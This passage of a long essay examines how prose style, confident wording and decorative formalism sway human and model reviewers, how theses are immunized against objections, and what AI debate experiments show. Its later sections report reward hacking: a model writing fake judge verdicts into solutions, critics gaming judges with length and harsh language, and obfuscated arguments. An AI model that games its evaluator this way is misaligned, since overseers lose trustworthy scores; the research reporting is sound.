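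Gordon Pennycook and colleagues went further in 2015 and tested sentences with almost no content. They asked people to rate the profundity of statements from online generators of New Age language and from the tweets of the wellness author Deepak Chopra. People who found these profound tended to rely more on intuition, score lower on cognitive tests and believe in the paranormal. These traits can't fully explain the guru effect, since Cohen hardly fits the description. In a 2022 experiment with over 10,000 participants in 24 countries, Hoogeveen and colleagues also found that people thought generated nonsense more credible if they believed it came from a scientist rather than a spiritual leader. An editor can remove that influence by hiding the author's name, but the prose can still sway readers.

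### Long words before and after language models

Readers' tastes can also change. In 1980 J. Scott Armstrong reported that management journals that were harder to read had more prestige. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, looked for a similar preference at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The data cover 32,638 submissions and 124,615 human reviews from 2018 to 2025.

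If reviewers' scores depend less on long words than they used to, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. To tell which, Zheng compared the human scores with machine reviews of the same conference's papers. Other researchers had generated these reviews in early 2025 with one family of models and one prompt, so the standard was the same for every year's papers. Zheng measured how much each abstract used words of three or more syllables that were not technical terms of the field.

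In 2018–2020, human reviewers scored papers at the 90th percentile for such words 0.075 standard deviations higher than papers at the median. By 2023–2025 the gap had shrunk to 0.002. The gap in the machine's scores barely changed, from 0.109 to 0.094. For the field's own jargon, the gap in human scores fell from 0.071 to 0.002, while the gap in the machine's scores was close to zero in both periods. Zheng ran the same analysis on 40 random word lists, and none showed a comparable decline.

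Zheng interprets this to mean that human reviewers discounted long words once anyone could produce them easily. The timing fits only roughly, because reviewers' preference for long words was already near zero for the 2023 conference, whose papers predate ChatGPT, and had also dipped in 2020. Zheng also did not hold the content fixed, so papers with longer words may have differed in other ways.

*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same conference, reached a different conclusion. It found that more readable papers had a slight advantage up to 2023, while difficult but concise ones did better in 2024 and 2025. When Zheng repeated the method on abstracts, the earlier correlation had the opposite sign and the later one disappeared. None of the readability measures remained significant after Zheng controlled for the number of authors and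 the other measures. Jung's team had used full papers, which may account for some of the difference, but their result is too fragile for an editor to rely on.

### Rewriting the same paper

Experiments that change only the style give better evidence. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, half accepted and half rejected, in four ways. One version imitated the vocabulary and sentence structure of native English speakers and another imitated those of non-native speakers, both without grammatical errors. The other two made the same claims as the original, one more confidently and one more cautiously. Six models then reviewed every version separately.

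For each reviewer, the table shows the ratio of pairs in which the first version scored higher to pairs in which the second did, leaving out ties. It also shows how often the reviewer would have accepted only one of the two versions.

| Reviewer | Native over non-native | Confident over cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
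| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

None of the preferences for native style was statistically significant, but all six reviewers preferred confident wording. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL would have accepted nearly every paper, so the wording hardly affected their decisions. Many of Gemini's reversals were probably due to chance, because its scores varied a lot even when it reviewed the same text repeatedly.

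Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confidence. On the researchers' measure, it also agreed with the human reviewers of the original papers more than those reviewers agreed with one another. An editor who chose a judge for its agreement with experts could therefore end up with the one most easily swayed by tone.

The preference is mostly a penalty on hedging. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered every reviewer's scores, while removing emphatic words significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

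Some of this penalty may be deserved, since hedges can remove content. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve the scope and meaning of every claim, but an automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions the lowest score, 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Still, a judge that penalizes every "perhaps" would reward a decisive style even when the author has good reason to be unsure. The DeepMind researchers' model learned that style from its own moral verdicts.

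Other results suggest that polish matters more than this experiment shows. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR papers with model-written papers on the same topics. A DeepSeek model acting as reviewer preferred the model-written paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%, although the model-written papers reported predicted results, not results from actual experiments. Human annotators compared 15 pairs with some of the largest gaps and chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the model's 33.3%. When a model rephrased 40% of the human papers' text, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10.

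A model that rephrases freely may remove hedges or repair unclear sentences, which could explain why its polishing raised scores when native-style rewriting did not. The difference could also arise because the reviewers in the two experiments came from different generations of models. Nobody has tested either explanation. Zheng's finding about long words is similarly uncertain. The native-style rewrites used more advanced vocabulary than the non-native ones, yet scores barely changed. Either papers with long words had other merits that raised their scores, or the rewrites changed too few words to affect the scores.

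All of these papers were about machine learning, where a reviewer can also look at experiments and results. A philosophy paper is often only prose, so its style could well influence a reviewer more.

### Why telling the judge to ignore style may not work

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed about the attributes 85.9% of the time (excluding two judges that were easily swayed by the order of the answers), but they gave the attributes different weights.

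Listing the important attributes in the prompt did not reliably change these weights in the intended direction. A better method kept a judge's ratings of the attributes but calculated the overall verdict with a formula fitted to examples, which raised average agreement with the reference verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%. An editor could likewise ask for separate ratings of an argument's logic, premises and style, and leave style out of the total.

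That works only if style does not affect the other ratings. A judge that mistakes symbols for rigour will give an argument a higher score for logic if it contains unnecessary notation. Model judges also agreed less about the attributes that matter most here. When they preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0%.

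### Useful and decorative formalism

Jung and colleagues found that ICLR papers with more equations received higher scores for their contribution in 2025. The reviewers may have been right, since formal notation can reveal things that ordinary language hides. Consider this argument against free will:

> If determinism is true, then given the past and the laws of nature, Ann has to raise her hand at noon. The past and the laws are what they are. So Ann has to raise her hand at noon.

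Let P be a complete description of the past and the laws, and let R mean that Ann raises her hand at noon. The symbol □ means "it could not have been false that", and the arrow means "if … then". The argument becomes:

- □(P → R)
- P
- therefore □R

The conclusion does not follow. By the same reasoning, since every mother must have a child and Ann is a mother, Ann could not have been childless. The argument needs the stronger premise □P, that the past and the laws could not have been different. This is hard to see in the English version because "has to" describes the link between the past and Ann's action in the first sentence, but the action itself in the last.

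The author could replace □P with the more plausible claim that nobody now has any choice about the past or the laws. The author would then need another rule, that people have no choice about whatever follows from things they have no choice about. Compatibilists can reject this rule, or insist that people do in some sense have a choice about the laws. The notation has helped both sides see where they disagree.

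Compare another formal version of the same view. Let F be a person's freedom and C the person's capacity for choice, and let D be 1 if determinism is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

F = (1 − D) × C

In words, the formula means that people are as free as their capacity for choice allows, unless determinism is true, in which case they are not free at all. The author builds that conclusion into the factor (1 − D) without giving any reason for it, and a compatibilist would drop the factor and write F = C.

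An editor can tell the two versions apart by translating the symbols into words and asking what the notation made it possible to discover. Formalizing the argument exposed a missing premise in the first version but added nothing to what the author already believed in the second. Even valid formal work can distract from a problem, for instance if an author proves an obvious step in symbols and leaves the disputed premise in a subordinate clause.

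### The opposite danger of clarity

Rewarding plain prose instead would create other ways to cheat. *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen 2021) argues that people treat the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a matter enough, so someone who can produce that feeling artificially can make them stop too early. People who understand something can easily sort cases, see connections, and come up with explanations and pass them on. A system of thought can offer the same ease without being accurate, and the inventors of such a system have an advantage because they don't have to make it fit the facts.

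Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical values that bureaucracies use. A draft on free will could have a similar effect with the claim that all incompatibilists confuse causes with compulsion. The idea is easy to grasp, and a reader can apply it to one opponent after another with a growing sense of insight. But compulsion plays no part in the argument about Ann, so the idea doesn't answer it. A clear draft makes such a failure easier to find, as long as the reader keeps looking. The editor can ask the reader to apply the draft's main idea to a strong opposing argument missing from the draft.

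A single number for the quality of an argument can also give an editor this false sense of clarity.

### The paraphrase test

An editor can test how much style affects a score by having the judge score several versions of the same argument. One could be in plain words, one in heavy jargon and one with an irrelevant equation like Eriksson's. Changing one feature at a time shows which ones change the score.

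The versions must make the same claims, which is hard to check automatically. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to compare passages with more cautious rewrites. The rewrites scored 0.998 out of 1, even though they contained nine times as many hedges as the originals. For a philosophical argument, it is safer to ask a reader who doesn't know the purpose of the test to list each version's premises and conclusion, and how certain the author is of each. If the lists differ, the editor should correct the rewrite before scoring it. The model that paraphrases a draft may also add a missing premise, and the draft should not get credit for that.

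Word counts need similar care. Zheng withdrew a finding about hype after discovering that most of the words on the hype list were ordinary machine-learning vocabulary. In philosophy, a list of overconfident words might include "necessarily", which is often a precise logical term.

The judge should score each version without seeing the others, and do so several times because its scores vary even for identical texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the editor averages eight scores for each version. The difference between two averages then has a standard error of 0.25. If the jargon version scores 0.8 points above the plain one, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A style effect that large could decide which of two competing drafts wins if their scores are only 0.6 points apart.

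If the score does not change, the rewrites may have been too similar to reveal a bias. Macharla Vasu's team checked for this by telling three reviewers to give substantial weight to style and presentation. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native-style version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, so the rewrites were different enough to reveal a bias.

Picking the highest-scoring draft amplifies even a small bias in the score. Suppose half of the editor's thousand drafts have a style that adds 0.4 standard deviations to the score but nothing to the quality, and that scores otherwise follow the same bell curve in both halves. A random draft with the style outscores a random draft without it 61% of the time, but the highest-scoring of all thousand has the style about 79% of the time.

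An editor who finds such a bias can have every draft rewritten in the same plain style and score only the rewrites. Technical terms should be checked one by one, because some are needed for precision. In the sentence about culpability, "supervenes on" means precisely that there is no difference in blame without a difference in how people have responded to reasons, but "diachronically extended" just means "over time". A term that adds nothing may be there to make an old idea look new. The editor can replace each term with its definition wherever it occurs. If a term needs different definitions in different places, the argument may depend on the ambiguity, as the one about Ann did.

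When a draft scores much lower after being rewritten in plain words, the rewrite may have lost something. The editor should ask the author, or a reader who admired the original, what is missing, and then add it. If nobody can say, the original probably scored higher because it was obscure. This test is close to Cohen's criterion for philosophical nonsense, that no one can make it clear. The test is fair only to writing that offers an argument. Some philosophers want to change how readers see the world more than to prove a thesis, and a paraphrase may destroy what is valuable in their work.

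Developers who train a model on the scores need to repeat the test with new kinds of rewrites, because the model may have replaced jargon with another stylistic feature, such as short, confident sentences.

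## Checking how an argument survived its objections

Plain prose makes a draft easier to criticize, so an editor can learn more from critics' attempts to refute it. A draft may survive because it is right, because it says too little for any objection to apply, or because its author changes what it means whenever an objection succeeds.

### Survival over many rounds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of the editor's thousand drafts are sound, 890 have a flaw and 10 are vacuous. In each round a critic raises one objection to every remaining draft, and the editor discards the drafts that can't be defended against it. Sound drafts survive a round with probability 0.95, because critics sometimes win with a bad objection. Flawed drafts survive with probability 0.6, and vacuous ones always survive. After n rounds there are on average 100 × 0.95ⁿ sound drafts, 890 × 0.6ⁿ flawed ones and 10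 vacuous ones.

| Rounds | Sound | Flawed | Vacuous | Sound share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 890 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 77 | 69 | 10 | 49% |
| 13 | 51 | 1 | 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 36 | 0 | 10 | 78% |
| 50 | 7.7 | 0 | 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 6% |

The objections remove nearly all the flawed drafts within about 13 rounds. After that, almost all the drafts they remove are sound, and from the 45th round vacuous drafts outnumber the sound ones that remain. A draft that has withstood 100 objections is therefore probably vacuous.

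The decline doesn't happen if critics can defeat a draft by pointing out that it rules nothing out. If this objection succeeds just one time in ten, vacuous drafts survive less often than sound ones, and after 50 rounds over 99% of the surviving drafts are sound.

Revision lowers the share of sound drafts if authors sometimes rescue a flawed draft by removing its content. If this has a 1 in 20 chance of happening each time an objection refutes a flawed draft, it adds about 45 vacuous drafts, and 40% of drafts are sound after 20 rounds instead of 78%.

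### Rescuing a thesis from a counterexample

An immunizing stratagem protects a thesis from objections without making it better supported. In *Science*, Popper (1957) called these conventionalist stratagems, after the view that scientific laws are conventions that no observation can refute. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he credits the philosopher Hans Albert with the word "immunized".

Psychological egoism, the thesis that everyone always acts from self-interest, has attracted many such rescues. *Psychological Egoism* (Feinberg 1978) states the thesis more exactly as the claim that the only thing anyone can desire as an end in itself is their own self-interest. Egoists can accept that people want others to be happy, as long as this is only a means to something for themselves. The usual counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is a soldier who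 throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him.

An egoist may reply that the soldier who fell on the grenade acted in his own interest because he did what he most wanted to do. But if satisfying any preference counts as self-interest, the thesis becomes trivially true of every intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the thesis then misses the obvious difference between this soldier and one who pushes somebody else onto the grenade. Popper's example of dishonestly saving a thesis in this way is a person who believes that all swans are white and, on meeting a black one, denies that it is a swan.

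The egoist can narrow the meaning of "acts" instead of broadening the meaning of "self-interest". The egoist might say that throwing oneself on a grenade is a trained reflex and so not really an action. When a critic mentions a woman who thought for months before giving a kidney to a stranger, the egoist calls that a compulsion.

Lakatos (1963) named this move monster-barring in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, an imaginary classroom discussion about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class is discussing the conjecture that a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces always equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil describes a cube with a cubic hollow inside it, for which 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, calls this a monster and insists that a polyhedron is a surface, so the example is really two polyhedra. The first pupil answers with two tetrahedra (pyramids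 with four triangular faces) joined along an edge, which form a single surface but give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds more conditions to the definition. Finally, the first pupil asks sarcastically why Delta doesn't define a polyhedron as anything for which the formula gives 2. An egoist would be doing the same by defining an action as something a person does from self-interest.

Delta keeps each new definition until the next counterexample, but an egoist can also alternate between two definitions. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, compares this to a medieval castle with a pleasant but poorly defended courtyard, the bailey, and a dank but secure tower, the motte. The egoist's bailey is the exciting claim that people care only about themselves, so that charity is hypocrisy. When someone mentions the soldier, the egoist retreats to the claim that people act on their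 own desires, then returns to the bailey once the critic has left. Shackel exposed the same pattern in Michel Foucault's writing by taking a passage and replacing the word "truth" throughout with Foucault's own definition of it, which turned dramatic statements into mundane ones. The same substitution turns "charity is self-interested" into "people who give to charity want to give to charity".

Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, presents a classification of five kinds of immunizing move that he developed with Johan Braeckman. The egoist's shifts of meaning all belong to the first kind, equivocation. The remaining four are these:

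- **Explaining only afterwards.** The egoist waits to hear what the soldier did before naming his motive, which was glory if he jumped and fear if he ran. Popper had noticed that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one by their feelings of inferiority.
- **Treating counterevidence as confirmation.** If the soldier sincerely wanted to save his friends, that shows how well people hide their motives from themselves. Critics reject egoism because they want to think well of themselves. Boudry compares Freud's claim that people attacked psychoanalysis because they had repressed wishes of their own.
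- **Changing the rules.** The egoist says that nobody can observe motives, so it is naive to demand evidence about them, but goes on making claims about everyone's motives.
- **Adding an invisible escape clause.** The soldier felt a flash of satisfaction, too brief for anyone to notice, and jumped in order to get it.

Some of these moves begin with a good observation. LaFollette's *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* describes how egoists point to people who were sure they had acted generously and later recognized a selfish motive, then conclude that everyone might be making the same mistake. According to Hauptli's *Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*, Feinberg finds no logical flaw in this argument but thinks such a sweeping generalization is unlikely to be true. The argument becomes a stratagem when the egoist can't describe any behaviour that would show someone wasn't deceived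 about their motives.

The appeal to satisfaction has a different fault. In a well-known story, Abraham Lincoln rescued some pigs and called the rescue selfish because it gave him peace of mind. Feinberg replies that helping the pigs could satisfy Lincoln only because he already wanted something other than his own happiness. This objection doesn't depend on measuring anyone's feelings, so proposing an unnoticeable flash of satisfaction doesn't answer it.

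Boudry distinguishes a strategy for protecting a thesis, which defenders bring in from outside, from a defence mechanism, which is part of the thesis itself. If the first draft of a paper already says that selfish people will deny being selfish, its author can dismiss those denials without revising the paper. An editor who looked only for suspicious revisions would miss this. Boudry also argues that these moves need no deliberate planning, and a language model that has to answer every objection could easily make them without aiming to mislead.

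### Revising in the open

The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue shows how to concede an objection honestly. His proof involves flattening a polyhedron into a network of triangles and removing them one by one. When a pupil finds an exception to his claim about these removals, the teacher restricts it to triangles on the boundary, but the pupil finds an exception to that too. The teacher then admits that he has to replace the claim. He refuses to make "surreptitious changes", such as saying that by "boundary triangle" he had meant one whose removal doesn't split the network.

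Even so, the teacher's next attempt is empty. He proposes removing the triangles in a way that keeps the total of vertices minus edges plus faces the same, and a pupil remarks that the total will then certainly stay the same. The teacher then claims that the triangles can be removed in some order that leaves the total unchanged until only one triangle is left. This claim could be false, so the pupils again have something to attack.

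An honest egoist could likewise admit that the soldier is a counterexample and claim only that people act from self-interest when they trade with strangers. This narrower claim rules out less, but it still rules out a shopkeeper who undercharges a stranger purely out of kindness. The egoist must also withdraw whatever depended on the broader claim. An egoist who still calls charity hypocrisy in the next chapter is using the narrower claim only as a motte, a position to retreat to when the broader claim is challenged.

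Alternatively, the egoist could keep the thesis and take on a new commitment, for instance that the soldier jumped because he expected people to honour him. On this view, soldiers who expect no reward and think nobody will ever find out don't sacrifice themselves. Popper accepts rescues of this kind because they add content. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers saved the theory by assuming an unknown planet further out. They used this assumption to work out where to point a telescope, and they found Neptune.

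### Protecting a young thesis

Popper didn't think that authors should abandon a thesis as soon as someone produces a counterexample. He thought that some dogmatism is fruitful even in science, because scientists who abandon a theory at the first difficulty never find out what it can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* adds that, on his view, scientists may keep a theory despite failed predictions if no rival predicts better. Philosophers are often in this position, since every well-known theory of free will faces awkward cases.

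It is hard to know when to stop defending a theory. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that Popper gave no objective measure of how much dogmatism is appropriate, and the history of astronomy doesn't supply one either. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led to Neptune, proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Both proposals were reasonable when he made them, but astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, until Einstein's theory explained the orbit without it.

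An editor can deal fairly with a young thesis without a general measure by letting the author write "I have no answer to this yet" and keep the thesis unchanged. The objection then stays on record, and later readers can compare the number of unanswered objections to the thesis with the number against rival views. Keeping the thesis unchanged becomes harmful when the author presents an unanswered objection as answered. A judge that rewards a reply to every objection encourages this, so the editor should score an honest "not yet" higher than an empty reply.

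### When nobody can find the flaw

A thesis can rule out a great deal and still be hard to refute if the argument for it is long enough. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano studied debates in which two people defended rival answers to a physics problem before a judge who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which both debaters knew was wrong although neither could say where the error was.

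One of their illustrations uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find.

A dishonest debater can spread an error much more thinly. Suppose F is false and A is some claim with a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues for F in two steps:

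- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one step is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can defend each step with two further steps built in the same way around another uncertain claim, which gives four steps, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, only one of 1,024 steps is false. A critic who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

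The honest opponent can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step holds up. Barnes and Christiano looked for reliable signs that distinguish the two cases and found none, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. One of their honest examples already had more than 20 parts after they had followed only one branch to its end. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

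An argument's length also affects how long a flaw survives. Suppose an argument has 30 necessary steps, one of them false, and the critic in each round attacks one step at random. The false step has a 29/30 chance of escaping each round and a 51% chance of escaping all of the first 20. A flawed draft in the original example would almost certainly have failed by then.

Philosophers are in a worse position than the physics debaters, who could at least find the right answer by solving the problem another way. Someone who suspects a 30-step defence of compatibilism is wrong has no independent proof that its conclusion is false. An experienced philosopher may feel that one of the steps is wrong, but Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often can't turn such a feeling into an argument that a judge can follow. There is reason to be cautious about a long argument even when nobody has found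 a flaw in it, because small doubts about each step add up.

Short arguments can also hide their flaws. The ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from the idea of a greatest possible being. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel sure that the argument is fallacious than to say exactly where the fallacy lies. In the 11th century, the monk Gaunilo challenged it without having to locate the fallacy, by arguing that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a greatest possible island. If the parallel is exact, the argument must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it. An editor can ask critics to look for a parallel with a false conclusion whenever they distrust an argument but can't fault any step. Defenders of the ontological argument reply that islands are different, so the critic has to show that the parallel holds.

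Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. The editor would therefore have critics check every step of a short argument, and would prefer several independent lines of support to one long chain. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes later theoretical work on rules for debates between AI systems that address this problem. No one has shown that such rules work for disputes about free will.

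### Keeping a log of objections

*Popper vs Conventionalism* (Forrester, 2017) quotes Popper's advice to learn the various stratagems for rescuing a theory, meet each with a suitable countermove, and test any rescued theory afresh. An editor can follow this advice by keeping a log. For each objection, someone other than the author records the critic's exact words, the reply, and what the thesis ruled out before and after the reply. The exact words matter because authors sometimes answer a weaker objection than the one they received.

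The table shows four possible replies to the soldier case. Before the objection, the thesis ruled out anyone ever wanting another person's good for its own sake.

| Reply | What the thesis rules out afterwards | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| He did what he most wanted to do. | Nothing | Immunized |
| He expected people to honour him. | The same as before, and also sacrifices by people who expect no reward | New commitment, to be tested |
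| I was wrong about soldiers, but the thesis holds for trade between strangers. | Selfless kindness in trade between strangers | Narrowed openly |
| I have no answer yet. | The same as before | Unanswered |

The second reply gets credit only if critics then test the new commitment. Otherwise an author could answer each objection with another bold claim that nobody has time to examine.

Before the first round, the author should also write down what would count against the thesis. Popper asked this of psychoanalysts, and contrasted them with Einstein, who had said that general relativity would be untenable if gravity did not shift the lines in the spectrum of light. An egoist might write, "I would give up the thesis if someone knowingly died for strangers without expecting any reward." At least one condition should be one that an informed critic believes has already been met. Otherwise the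 author can choose only safe ones, such as the discovery of a person with no desires. An author can sometimes be right to keep the thesis after a condition is met, but the log should record this and the author should explain why. Writing down conditions also exposes built-in defences, because an author whose thesis explains away every possible case will have none to list.

The editor should then bring in critics who have not seen the earlier rounds. The first critics may have gradually accepted a redefinition that a newcomer would find strange, and the author has had time to adapt to their usual objections. Each new critic should read only the current draft and list what its thesis rules out before criticizing it. If these lists are much shorter than the one from the first round, the thesis has lost content, even if the author denies it.

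For drafts written by a language model, the editor can use a technique that Barnes and Christiano call cross-examination. They propose saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. Later attacks on the argument can't affect the copy's answer. In the egoist's case, the editor would ask a copy saved before the soldier objection whether "self-interest" includes the satisfaction of any desire. If the answer is yes, the thesis was trivial from the start, and if it is no, the reply about what the soldier most wanted changed the term's meaning. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so the editor should ask several copies. With human authors, Barnes and Christiano put the question to a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement.

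All this depends on how good the critics are, which the editor can test by planting flaws. The editor takes arguments that experts have carefully examined and judged sound, inserts a flaw into half of them, and gives them all to the critics without saying which ones are flawed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critics refute 16 of 20 flawed arguments and wrongly reject one of 20 sound ones. If half of the drafts they later review are sound, the probability that a surviving draft is sound is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2), or 83%. If they had caught only six of the flaws, it would be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7), or 58%, little better than the 50% before review.

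The planted flaws should resemble the ones the editor fears. They could include terms redefined halfway through an argument, theses that no longer claim anything, and single false steps in arguments of different lengths. If critics catch nearly every false step in five-step arguments but only a third in 30-step arguments, they can be trusted to check short drafts but not long ones. The editor can then ask authors for shorter arguments, or give each critic only a few steps to check.

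## Training a critic alongside the author

Planted flaws show how good the critics are when the test is run. If developers then keep training the author against those critics, the author may learn to write flaws that they miss, and surviving their objections will be weaker evidence of quality. Training the critic as well might help. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, state that for this kind of training to succeed, models must get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at making them. In their experiment, judges of reading-comprehension debates became more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. But the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the result doesn't show whether an author would learn to choose better answers.

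### Mathematics with a weak judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the score. They chose competition mathematics because they could check the final answers, which they kept out of the training. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both author and critic. The author wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short objection, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge and voted eight times on whether the author's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Training improved the model in both roles but never changed the judge, which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The author's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and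 soon exceeded it.

For comparison, the researchers also trained an author without a critic. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less reliable. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if its verdicts carry no information:

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

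Here a and b are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and c and d are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. In an invented example, an author writes 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions. At first the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.53. Later it accepts 69 of the correct ones and 27 of the wrong ones, and the coefficient falls to 0.20. The author's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although it solves no more problems than before.

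The author without a critic did something like this by writing the judge's verdict into its solutions. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters one by one to the top of a secretary's pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters afterwards. The author answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may bring it later, so the correct answer is 704. The author then added imagined verdicts from a critic and a judge, with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", and the real judge accepted the solution. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

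With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the author did not learn to impersonate the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for an author trained on the true answers. The critic closed 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the other two runs.

Two points is a small gain. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. With a critic, training for too long lowers accuracy much less.

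Part of the delay may be due to weaker optimization rather than the critic. In the runs with a critic, the researchers used a learning rate only a quarter as high for stability, and only half of each batch trained the author, so each step optimized the author less. There were also only three runs without a critic and four with one. The statistical comparison of the peaks treats several solutions to the same problem as independent, so it overstates how certain the two-point difference is.

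A second experiment gives some further support for the critic's role. The researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its explanations to under 50 words. The author without a critic then exploited the judge sooner. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer, and letting the author reply to the critic helped further, though a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

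### Critics that game the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the author's accuracy collapsed. If the author loses no matter what it writes, it can't learn from its rewards which solutions are better.

The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and all three caps prevented the collapse. A short critique can be enough to expose an error. In one problem, the author calculated a lower limit for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in under 100 words that no permitted numbers produce that value, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

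But the caps did not make the critic honest. In some runs, the researchers instructed it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but later almost stopped, because its reward was higher when the author lost. It objected to skipped steps, but also to supposed ambiguities, such as whether "number" meant a real or a complex number. Under a 150-word cap, it used more bold type and emphatic language. The researchers acknowledge that a cap can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

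*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, which trained authors and critics on easier mathematics problems and gave them more room, with several hundred words per turn. The trained authors became more accurate, and with a weak judge they did better than authors trained without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the four-turn version, some critics first agreed with the author and then attacked in the last turn, when the author could no longer reply. A stronger judge was also vulnerable, but less so. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts.

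Authors improved even as the judge got worse. Wells and colleagues suggest that an author still has an incentive to write the best solution it can, even if the judge will probably reject it. As a made-up example, suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Training compares several answers to the same question, so the correct ones still get more reward on average. The author stops learning only when both acceptance rates approach zero.

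This may be good enough for mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the author's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the author improves. An editor of philosophy has to care whether the critic lies, because objections and replies are part of what readers want from a paper. If a critic condemns everything, the editor can't use its objections to identify weak drafts, even if the drafts are getting better.

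### Whether the critic has to improve

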